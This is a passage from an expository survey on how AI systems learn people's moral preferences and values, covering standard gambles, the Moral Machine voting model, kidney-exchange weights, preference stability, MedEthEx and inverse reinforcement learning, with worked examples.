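A standard gamble fills this gap by putting the risk into the question. An interviewer offers the middle outcome for certain, or a gamble with probability $p$ of the best outcome and $1-p$ of the worst, and varies $p$ until the person finds the two equally good. At that point their expected utilities are equal:

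$$u(\text{middle}) = p\,u(\text{best}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{worst})$$

If we set the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0, the middle outcome is worth $100p$. One patient might be indifferent at $p = 0.6$ and another at $p = 0.95$, so dialysis is worth 60 to the first and 95 to the second. An operation with a 90% chance of success has an expected utility of 90, so it is a better choice than dialysis for the first patient and a worse one for the second, even though both rank the outcomes in the same order.

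A designer could use the same question to set the numbers in van Otterlo's car program, by asking people what risk to the passenger they would accept to save one pedestrian for certain. Anyone who agreed with the program's 30 to 10 ratio would accept a risk of one in three. The break-even value of 3.33 corresponds to a risk of one in nine, so the car would drive into the wall if people's answer was higher than that.

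Standard gambles have their own problems. They assume that people's choices between risks follow expected utility, and they depend on fine distinctions between small probabilities. If one person would accept a 1% risk of death to be rid of a condition and another only 0.1%, the condition is ten times as bad for the first, but few people have a clear sense of the difference between those risks. The wording can also affect the answers. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people may answer differently if the same dilemma is described in another way or the dilemmas come in a different order.

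### A vote among 1.3 million models

Conitzer and colleagues also suggested modelling many people's moral values and deciding by a vote among the models. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from visitors' answers on the Moral Machine website. Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups the car should spare. The data contain 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people.

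The system describes each option with 23 numbers. These are indicators for whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally, the count of each of 20 kinds of character (such as a girl, a male executive or a dog), and the total count. Each voter has a vector of weights $\beta$, one for each number, and the utility of an option $x$ is the weighted sum $\beta^\top x$. With normally distributed errors, the chance that the voter prefers $x$ to $z$ is $\Phi(\beta^\top(x - z))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm fits the weights by maximizing the likelihood, which, unlike the likelihood in EM, has no separate local peaks.

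A car in an emergency has no time to consult more than a million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights in advance. The car then selects the option with the highest utility under the average weights. They prove that, in the averaged model, this option is a winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never hurts an option for moving up in the rankings.

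The theorem doesn't guarantee that the averaged model agrees with the voters. Suppose two voters prefer A to B by 1 unit each, and a third prefers B by 3. The average is one third of a unit in favor of B, so the car selects B. But under the individual models, each of the first two voters chooses A 84% of the time and the third almost never chooses it, so A is expected to get 56% of the votes. Averaging gives more influence to people with large weights. The unit is the size of a person's errors, so these may just be the people who answer most consistently.

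In practice, this disagreement is rare. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The winners matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little, but not that the individual models match what people would choose, because both sides of the comparison use the same learned weights.

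The individual models may be unreliable, because each has 23 weights and each voter gave only about 14 answers. Some set of weights will often predict all 14 answers correctly, and doubling those weights raises the likelihood further, so maximum likelihood alone may not give finite estimates. In simulations with only ten weights per voter, Noothigattu and colleagues' method picked the right collective choice among five options 84% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92% after 100.

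Noothigattu and colleagues report that later work improved on this. Kim and colleagues predicted Moral Machine choices more accurately by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights. Lee and colleagues applied the voting method to a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. They surveyed a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices.

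Conitzer and colleagues hope that combining people's judgments will make the result more ethical, because one person's moral mistakes will cancel out against other people's. This should work for mistakes that people make independently, but it can't remove a prejudice that most of them share. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, a study of kidney allocation discussed below, cites *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) for the warning that aggregation can also dilute minorities' opinions in a divided population. The choice of features limits what anyone's answers can express. Moral Machine included gender and profession, which many people think a car should ignore, and left out the probability and severity of injuries.

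### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney their body would reject. A kidney exchange lets them swap donors with other patients in the same position, and an algorithm finds the swaps. Often several sets of swaps would give the largest possible number of transplants, and the algorithm has to choose between them. Freedman and colleagues learned weights for making this choice.

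They began by asking 100 people which attributes of patients an allocation policy should and shouldn't consider. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9). The researchers gave each of these attributes two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Another 289 people then each compared all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting kinds of patient, which produced 8,092 choices.

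Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry score for each kind of patient. The utilities below are the logarithms of those scores. The last column gives the evenly spaced weights the researchers tried as an alternative.

| Patient | Score | Utility | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 0.236 | −1.44 | 0.999 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | −2.27 | 0.998 |
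| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 | −2.66 | 0.997 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 0.036 | −3.33 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 0.024 | −3.73 | 0.995 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 | −4.48 | 0.994 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 0.003 | −5.89 | 0.993 |

On average, being 70 instead of 30 lowers the utility by 2.4, heavy drinking by 2.0 and cancer by 1.2. These numbers predict choices well, but it would be a mistake to use the scores to measure how much good a transplant does. If we did, one patient in the top row would count for more than four in the second row, since 4 × 0.236 is only 0.944. Noothigattu and colleagues object to using the scores as measures of social benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, they argue, it doesn't follow that saving the young one is nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues recognise the problem too, and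 because they never asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients, their algorithm first maximises the number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The exchange matched about 62% of patients overall, with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but using them meant that patients in the top row were matched nearly twice as often as those in the bottom row. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match by blood type, because the patient is type O or the donor is type AB.

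Replacing the scores with the evenly spaced weights made very little difference, although it can change which plan is chosen. Suppose the exchange can save either one patient from the top row and one from the bottom, or two from the second row. The first plan has the higher total under the scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second does under the evenly spaced weights, 1.998 to 1.993. Such reversals were evidently rare in the simulations or balanced each other out. The results depended mostly on the ranking, which is reassuring because choices between outcomes that are certain give much better evidence about rankings than about sizes. It wouldn't be reassuring for a program that weighs one patient against two, or a transplant against a risk, because those choices also depend on sizes.

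Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which would need more detailed attributes and the views of patients, donors and doctors. A single score for each kind of patient also hides differences between respondents. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addresses those differences.

### People who change their answers

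These methods all assume that each person has stable utilities. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their attributes to make the repeats harder to recognise. One study used four attributes and had 19 people in the final analysis, and the other used five and had 52.

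When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On pairs that divided the respondents, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. Of the 52 people, 47 changed an answer at least once. Accidental choices don't seem to explain this, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one on the divisive pairs.

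People changed their answers most when the two patients were close in utility. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, and on the divisive pairs the utility gap correlated with answer stability at 0.43. A random-utility model predicts this pattern. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, the estimated gap is ln(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8. On this view, changed answers help measure how strong a preference is.

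The results are more troubling for models that pool everyone's answers. In one pair, respondents chose patient A 52.9% of the time, although each person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. Most people had a clear preference, but they disagreed about which patient to choose. A pooled Bradley-Terry model would infer a gap of 0.12, as if they were almost indifferent. With only 52 people, the majority for A could also easily be due to chance in who took part.

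Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched about 80% of the time, against 74% for models of different people. When they trained models on answers from a fixed rule, the predictions matched only 88% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rule exactly. The small sample would therefore produce more than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions even if that person followed a fixed rule.

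### When noise can be modelled

Noise in a person's answers is no obstacle if the model includes it, the errors are independent, and the underlying preference is stable. If a person departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, a designer who asks once has a 14% chance of being misled. Asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the risk to 5%, and asking five times reduces it to 2%.

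The reply fails when the preference itself changes. Suppose someone favors patient A in the first five sessions, then reconsiders and favors B in the last five. Their answers split evenly, so the model's estimate of the gap is zero and it treats the person as indifferent, although they never were. Asking more often over the same period would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for such changes in a larger study of 404 people, who completed three to five sessions of 60 kidney choices. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on separate sessions from the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart in time, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

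The researchers then divided people by whether their answers to repeated questions were stable and whether the models of their separate sessions agreed. The largest group, with 153 people, was unstable on both measures, and models of these people made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often than models of the 147 who were stable on both. Much of that gap is expected, because people who answer erratically are hard to predict even if their values never change. Better evidence that values changed is that the unstable group's errors increased as more questions passed since the training data, whereas pure noise would have kept the error rate level. The increase was clear for three of the four sessions that the researchers trained on.

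Even when a change is real, the designer has to decide whether to follow it. People whose answers to repeated questions were stable tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. Keswani and colleagues explain that giving recent answers more weight makes sense for a considered change of mind, while methods that resist noise make sense for lapses of attention. Because a designer can't tell from choices alone which has happened, they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

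Noise models also fail when the utility function has the wrong form. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten used thresholds or gave an attribute more weight in some ranges than in others. Some dropped attributes to simplify a decision, or awarded points for favorable ones. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

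A model that uses weighted sums can treat a threshold as noise. Suppose someone choosing between otherwise identical patients is indifferent between zero drinks a day and two, but always prefers two to four. A weighted sum has to give both two-drink differences the same effect. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts that this person will choose the lighter drinker 75% of the time in both, when the true rates are 50% and 100%. Collecting more answers wouldn't fix this, but fitting a separate utility for each level of drinking would.

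Indifference also needs separate treatment. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time without being inconsistent, though the result still matters to the patients. Newer systems still have trouble with indifference. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with people on such dilemmas. Further training on human answers brought the models closer to people's choices and made them express indecision more often, but not reliably in the right cases. The paper suggests training models to match the distribution of people's answers instead of predicting one answer for each dilemma.

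A program that maximises expected utility discards that distribution when it acts. If it learns a utility gap of 0.12 from a 52.9% majority, it will give the kidney to the same kind of patient every time. The designer could instead have it use a lottery when the gap is that small, but would have to choose the cut-off by hand.

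## Learning weights for named duties and values

Designers can also name the ethical considerations themselves and have an algorithm learn only how much each one matters. This approach is a hybrid of what Tolmeijer and colleagues call top-down systems, which start from an ethical theory, and bottom-up systems, which learn from examples. The kidney-exchange and Moral Machine models also had weights, but for observable features such as a patient's age or the number of victims. Comfort and respect for autonomy are harder to measure, so a model that weighs them also needs a way to score them.

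### Four cases and a rule

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the training of MedEthEx, a program that advises on one kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy all bear on the choice. They are prima facie duties, W. D. Ross's term for obligations that a stronger duty can override. Ross left conflicts between them to intuition, but Anderson and colleagues wanted a procedure for resolving them.

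An expert scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Suppose a patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The experts favor accepting because his decision is fully autonomous. If he had misunderstood the facts or been under pressure, accepting would have scored only +1 for autonomy.

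The program learned from four cases. The numbers below are the score for accepting minus the score for trying again.

| Refused treatment and reason | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic for a deadly infection, religious belief | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| 2. Relief for symptoms of a virus, false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy for a few more months, denial of the cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
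| 4. Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical clauses that cover every positive example and no negative one. The positive examples were the four correct choices, and the negative ones were the same choices reversed. The learned rule ranks one action above another if its lead on the duties meets any of these conditions:

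- autonomy at least 3
- avoiding harm at least −1, doing good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- avoiding harm at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
- doing good at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or the loss of a large benefit.

This dilemma has only 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), and Anderson and colleagues report that the rule covers the 14 it wasn't trained on. This result is modest because the rule's first clause alone decides the nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal. The answers came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so the rule reflects the views of very few people.

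Anderson and colleagues planned to try the rule on other dilemmas with the same three duties, where it would need revision. Suppose two actions are equal on harm, but the first is 3 points worse on doing good and 1 point worse on autonomy. The rule's second clause still ranks the first action higher. The 18 training cases include no such pair, so they didn't rule this out. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the clause extends speculatively beyond its example, and they would tighten it when a counterexample appeared. Meier, Hein and colleagues later aimed for a wider range in *METHAD*, which presents an algorithm that advises on various dilemmas in medical institutions.

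Anderson and colleagues chose logical clauses because they thought linear weights couldn't express how the duties relate. Their four cases support this, since no positive weights fit all four. Let $n$, $b$ and $a$ be positive weights for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. Case 3 requires $n + b > a$, while case 1 requires $3a > 4(n + b)$. Together these imply $3a > 4a$, which is impossible for positive $a$.

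The result depends on the scoring scale, though, so whoever sets the scale partly decides how the duties are weighed. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +9 instead of +2, weights of 4, 2 and 3 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The autonomy term would be worth 30 points for such a refusal, more than the 24 points for the greatest harm and the greatest loss of benefit combined. For any other refusal it would be worth 6 points, less than the 8 for moderate harm.

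### What a weight means

The 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues uses linear weights. They illustrate it with a driver choosing between two routes. The values are efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel use. The scores are negative because using less time and fuel is better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
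| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, even though the city route is better on efficiency, the value with the larger weight. The motorway's advantage of 0.8 on fuel is larger than its disadvantage of 0.3 on time, even when the disadvantage counts double. The driver would choose the city route only if efficiency's weight were more than about 2.7 times sustainability's (0.8/0.3).

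Converting the times from hours to minutes changes the efficiency scores to −108 and −126. With the same weights, the totals are −218 and −253.2, so the city route now scores higher. To keep the driver's original preference, the weight on efficiency has to fall from 2 to 1/30. Sustainability then has 30 times the weight of efficiency instead of half, although the driver's preferences haven't changed. A weight is an exchange rate between two units, and it measures importance only if the units are comparable.

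### Learning the meanings, then the weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the first of the method's two steps value grounding. For each value, the algorithm learns a reward function that scores every action in every state for that value alone. Each action in a state therefore has a list of rewards, one per value, which makes the decision process multi-objective. A route's score for a value is the sum of that value's rewards along the route.

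Each training example compares two routes on one value. An expert gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much better the first route is, and the algorithm fits rewards to these numbers using the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula gives the strength of a judgement here, whereas in earlier examples it gave the frequency of a choice. If experts said only which route was better, they would reveal only the order of the routes, but weighted sums also depend on how much the routes' rewards differ.

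The experts have to answer very precisely. The motorway's advantage of 0.8 on fuel corresponds to an answer of 0.69. An expert who answered 0.64 would imply an advantage of only 0.58. This is less than the 0.6 that the city route gains on time after weighting, so the model would recommend the wrong route. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could instead rate each route on a simple scale, and the designer could calculate the answers from the ratings. But each value would then be measured in points on its own scale, and a weight of 2 would mean only that one point of efficiency is worth two of sustainability.

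They prove that the learned scores don't have to match the true ones exactly. Adding a constant to all the scores for one value, or multiplying the scores for every value by the same factor, doesn't change the preferences that a given set of weights implies. Multiplying the scores for different values by different factors would change those preferences, as the conversion to minutes did.

The second step, value-system identification, learns one person's weights from their behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and works out how someone with those weights would behave. It then compares how often the model and the person take each action in each state, and adjusts the weight $w_v$ of each value:

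$$w_v \leftarrow w_v + \lambda \sum_{s,a} \big(\mu[s,a] - \hat\mu[s,a]\big)\, R_v(s,a)$$

Here $\mu$ is the person's count for action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat\mu$ is the model's count, $R_v$ is the reward for value $v$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. For example, if the person's routes save more fuel than the model's, the weight on sustainability goes up. The weights stop changing once the model and the person behave identically.

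### Firefighters and Shanghai roads

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps in simulations, where they knew the true rewards and weights. In the first simulation, a firefighter responds to a high-rise fire. It has seven actions and 1,200 states, which describe details such as the fire's intensity and the number of occupants. The two values are professionalism, or following good practice, and proximity, or saving lives above all else. Containing a fire earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. Gathering information about the building earns 1.0 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity if the firefighter knows little about it. At a single step, gathering information therefore scores higher than containing the fire only if professionalism has more than about 78% of the weight.

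The algorithm learned the two reward functions from 10,000 comparisons each. Under each of six weightings, the learned and true rewards ranked two random courses of action the same way at least 98.7% of the time. The second step recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002.

These are excellent results, but the conditions were favorable. The algorithm had the exact frequencies with which each simulated firefighter would take every action, rather than a limited set of recorded actions. The firefighters also followed the model of choice that the algorithm assumes. And agreement with the true rewards doesn't show that those rewards are right. The paper explains that evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but its formula subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter's knowledge is good. This looks like a slip in a hand-set number,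 and an algorithm that learned the reward perfectly would reproduce it.

The second simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Comfort was higher on slower roads. The algorithm learned the meanings of the values almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons for each, and the learned weights led to exactly the same routes as the simulated drivers', apart from ties. Yet some of the weights were wrong:

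| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.29, 0.67, 0.05 | 99.6% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about fuel at all, but the algorithm assigned 15% of the weight to sustainability and cut the weight on efficiency by a third. This happened because fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together. For the same distance, a residential street uses 20 units of fuel and takes 67 units of time, while a primary road uses 12 and takes 14. A driver who wants to save time often saves fuel too, so several sets of weights fit the same routes.

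This has little effect on predictions for the same driver on the same roads, but it would matter if someone read the weights as a description of the driver's values, or used them where fuel and time were no longer correlated. For instance, with a more efficient engine on slow roads, the learned weights could favor slower routes to save fuel that this driver doesn't care about.

### Whether people mean the same thing

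The method assumes that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is reasonable in some fields, such as medicine, but give fairness as a counterexample, since it can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. Suppose half the staff of a hospital think a rota is fair if it repays people who covered earlier shifts, and the other half think it is fair only if everyone works the same hours. An algorithm that averages their judgements could score the two kinds of rota as equally fair, which nobody on the staff believes. It would then have to attribute a strong preference for either rota to some other value.

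A label can take on a meaning that nobody chose, even when its definition has been agreed. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used the stated choices of 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The values were time, cost and comfort. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. When a route was better in only one of these ways, which happened in 28% of the comparisons, the algorithm determined which route counted as more comfortable.

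A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices and put 99% of the weight on comfort. The researchers suggest that the algorithm exploited the undefined comparisons, where it could score whichever route people preferred as the more comfortable one. Its comfort scores could also draw on time and cost. The 99% therefore doesn't show that Swiss travellers care about almost nothing but comfort. Checking the learned meaning against the definition wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the two agreed on every comparison the researchers had defined.

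Separate weights for three groups raised the match to 84.5%. About 262 travellers still had nearly all their weight on comfort, 88 had most of it on time, and 38 had most of it on cost.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the grouping to sequences of decisions, again with one shared meaning for each value. In a simulation of 28 drivers, the learned weights matched about 91% of the drivers' overall preferences in new comparisons, but the learned meaning of comfort matched only 75% of their judgements about comfort. A designer who tested only the overall predictions would miss this mismatch and give users misleading explanations of decisions that depended on comfort.

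### Whether people choose by their values

The 2026 method for individuals also assumes that people act rationally on their values and consider anything else only to break ties, but real choices have other causes. For example, a parent who drives through the city to drop off a child might seem to value efficiency over sustainability. Among the Swiss travellers, 23% of the group that favored time were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. Business travellers may care more about time, but their employers may also have paid for their tickets. If so, the same people could show a different "value system" on holiday.

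Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that adding up weighted scores can reproduce the results of human deliberation, though they don't claim that people consciously deliberate this way. They hope the assumption holds, and leave testing it on real sequences of decisions to future work. Their simulations can't test it, because the simulated agents satisfy this assumption by design.

### What linear weights can't express

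Some reasonable preferences don't fit any set of linear weights. Suppose an archive has three possible policies. One scores 10 for access and 0 for privacy, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. If access has weight $w$ and privacy has weight $1 - w$, the totals are $10w$, $10(1 - w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the compromise never wins. But someone who thinks an archive shouldn't sacrifice either value completely would choose the compromise. An algorithm that learned linear weights from that person's choices would have to treat that choice as an error.

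Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues couldn't have found this problem with their simulated firefighters, because they gave each one linear weights. They recommend research on non-linear combinations and on weights that depend on context. For example, a driver might generally put efficiency first but put sustainability first in densely populated areas. A separate set of weights for each context would remain readable, while a neural network that combined the values could be more expressive but would be harder to interpret.

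Adding up rewards step by step imposes another limit. Suppose a care robot has time for two visits and two patients each want one. Visiting both is fairer than visiting one of them twice. But if the reward for fairness depends only on the current state and action, the second visit gets the same score no matter who received the first, unless the designer includes a record of past visits in the state.

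An absolute prohibition is harder still. Suppose an archivist will never knowingly disclose a confidential file, however much the public would gain. A linear model has to give disclosure a finite penalty, which a large enough gain outweighs, as with the hospital robot's penalty for abandoning a patient. If no release could be worth more than 1,000 points, a penalty of 1,001 would be enough, just as a high enough score for autonomy was enough in the medical cases. But an expected-utility program would also apply that penalty to small risks. A 1% chance of accidentally exposing a file would carry an expected penalty of about 10 points, so the program would block any release that had this risk and was worth less than that. The archivist might accept the risk, because the prohibition is only on knowing disclosure.

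MedEthEx can express a prohibition directly. Under its first clause, a fully autonomous refusal prevails whatever the harm, so nobody has to set a penalty. But the rule doesn't include probabilities, so it can't distinguish a 1% risk of harm from a 50% risk unless an expert first gives them different scores.

Learning the penalty from behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the archivist has refused to disclose files for gains as high as 50 points. Any penalty above 50 fits that record. If the algorithm learns a penalty of 60, its output will match every decision the archivist has made, but it will disclose a file when the gain exceeds 60.

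## Learning rewards from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of the actions a person took in each state and infers rewards that would explain them. Designers usually supply the rest of the Markov decision process, including the transition probabilities and the discount. The algorithm assumes that the person was trying, at least roughly, to maximise their total expected reward.

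A program that has learned a person's rewards can work out what to do in new situations. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program that only copies the person, by predicting their usual action in each state, works only in situations like the recorded ones. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. It inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, including how they trade distance against traffic, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

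### A road past a school

Suppose drivers can take a road past a school or a detour that avoids it. When the detour takes 2 extra minutes, 80% of them choose it. When it takes 4 extra minutes, 50% do. Let $a$ be the reward for avoiding the school and $c$ the cost of each extra minute. With $t$ extra minutes, the detour's advantage is $a - ct$. The logit model, which is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to choices like these, sets the log-odds of taking the detour equal to this advantage:

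$$\ln\frac{P(\text{detour})}{P(\text{school road})} = a - ct$$

The two observations give two equations:

$$a - 2c = \ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, \qquad a - 4c = \ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $2c = 1.39$, so each minute reduces the reward by 0.69 and avoiding the school is worth 2.77, or four minutes.

The four-minute figure is more meaningful than the other two numbers, which are measured relative to the size of the drivers' random errors. If 94% of drivers took the detour at 2 extra minutes and 50% still took it at 4, the other two numbers would double, but avoidance would still be worth four minutes. The designer needs both observations, because the 80% alone would also fit drivers who don't care about time at all.

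The model can also use these numbers to predict what drivers would do if the roads changed. If a speed bump slowed the school road by a minute, the detour would take 3 minutes longer than the school road instead of 4, and the model predicts that 67% of drivers would take it. A program that copied drivers' past choices would have no record of a 3-minute detour.

Choices often have later consequences, so the full method needs a decision process. Suppose the detour passes a shop the drivers need, saving them a minute later in the day. A detour that adds 4 minutes to the drive then adds only 3 to the day, so drivers who split evenly over taking it value avoiding the school at 3 minutes. An algorithm that counted only driving time would overestimate how much they care about the school. Inverse reinforcement learning instead compares the total expected reward that follows each action.

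### Finding every reward that fits

Stuart Russell first posed the problem in 1998. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and number the actions so that $a_1$ is always the one the person takes. The rewards fit if, for every other action $a$,

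$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward from each state if the person carries on as observed. The first bracket compares the states that the two actions lead to. The condition therefore means that the person could never expect a better future by departing from their policy for one step. Oh derives it in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

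If a nurse can be in the emergency bay or the office, and always goes to the bay or stays there, the condition reduces to $R(\text{bay}) \ge R(\text{office})$. Rewards of 10 and 0 fit, as do 1 and 0.9, and even 0 and 0, because every policy is optimal when the rewards are equal. To avoid empty answers like 0 and 0, Ng and Russell looked for rewards that separate the observed policy from its alternatives as clearly as possible. This gives the designer a way to choose among rewards, but the preference for clear separation comes from the researchers and isn't evidence about the nurse.

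### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a more achievable goal. They wanted a program to perform as well as the person, whether or not it found the person's true rewards. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, such as minutes of driving and whether the car passes a school. Each policy $\pi$ then has expected feature totals

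$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

and its total reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the program's totals match the person's, it must earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Average the feature totals over the person's recorded behaviour.
2. Start with any policy and work out its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the person beats every policy tried so far by the largest margin.
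4. Find the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
5. Stop if the margin is now small. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a small number of rounds and that its performance comes close to the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown rewards. The guarantee depends on the designer listing every feature that matters to the expert. If the list contained only time and fuel, a program could match careful drivers on both and still drive past the school on every trip.

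Even with the right features, very different policies can have the same totals. Suppose detours that add 2, 3 and 4 minutes are equally common. The two policies below both add an average of 1.87 minutes per trip and pass the school on 34% of trips.

| Extra minutes | Take the detour, logit model | Take the detour, another policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% |

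Nobody would expect drivers to avoid the school more often when it costs them more time, but feature matching alone doesn't rule this out.

### The maximum-entropy likelihood

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose. Among all the behaviours with the right totals, their method selects the one with the highest entropy, which means the most random one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) describes this as a cure for the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. The idea is to assume nothing about the person beyond what the totals require. Each possible course of action $\tau$, with feature totals $f(\tau)$, then has the probability

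$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{w \cdot f(\tau')}}$$

Two trips with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trip about 2.7 times as likely. With only two routes, this is the logit model, so it gives the sensible column of the table.

The algorithm finds the weights by maximum likelihood. The slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is the person's total for that feature minus the model's total, which gives the rule that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use to learn weights. The formula assumes that people control exactly what happens. When chance plays a part, researchers use a later version called maximum causal entropy, in which the person chooses one step at a time without knowing how future chance events will turn out.

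Rawat and Rust show that economists reached nearly the same formulas by assuming instead that people make definite choices based partly on facts the researcher can't see. Some of the 20% of drivers who pass the school to save 2 minutes may be on their way to an emergency. If we treat the randomness as error, these drivers chose wrongly. Both interpretations fit the same percentages, but a program that maximises the learned reward would always take the 2-minute detour, even in an emergency.

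### Keeping several answers open

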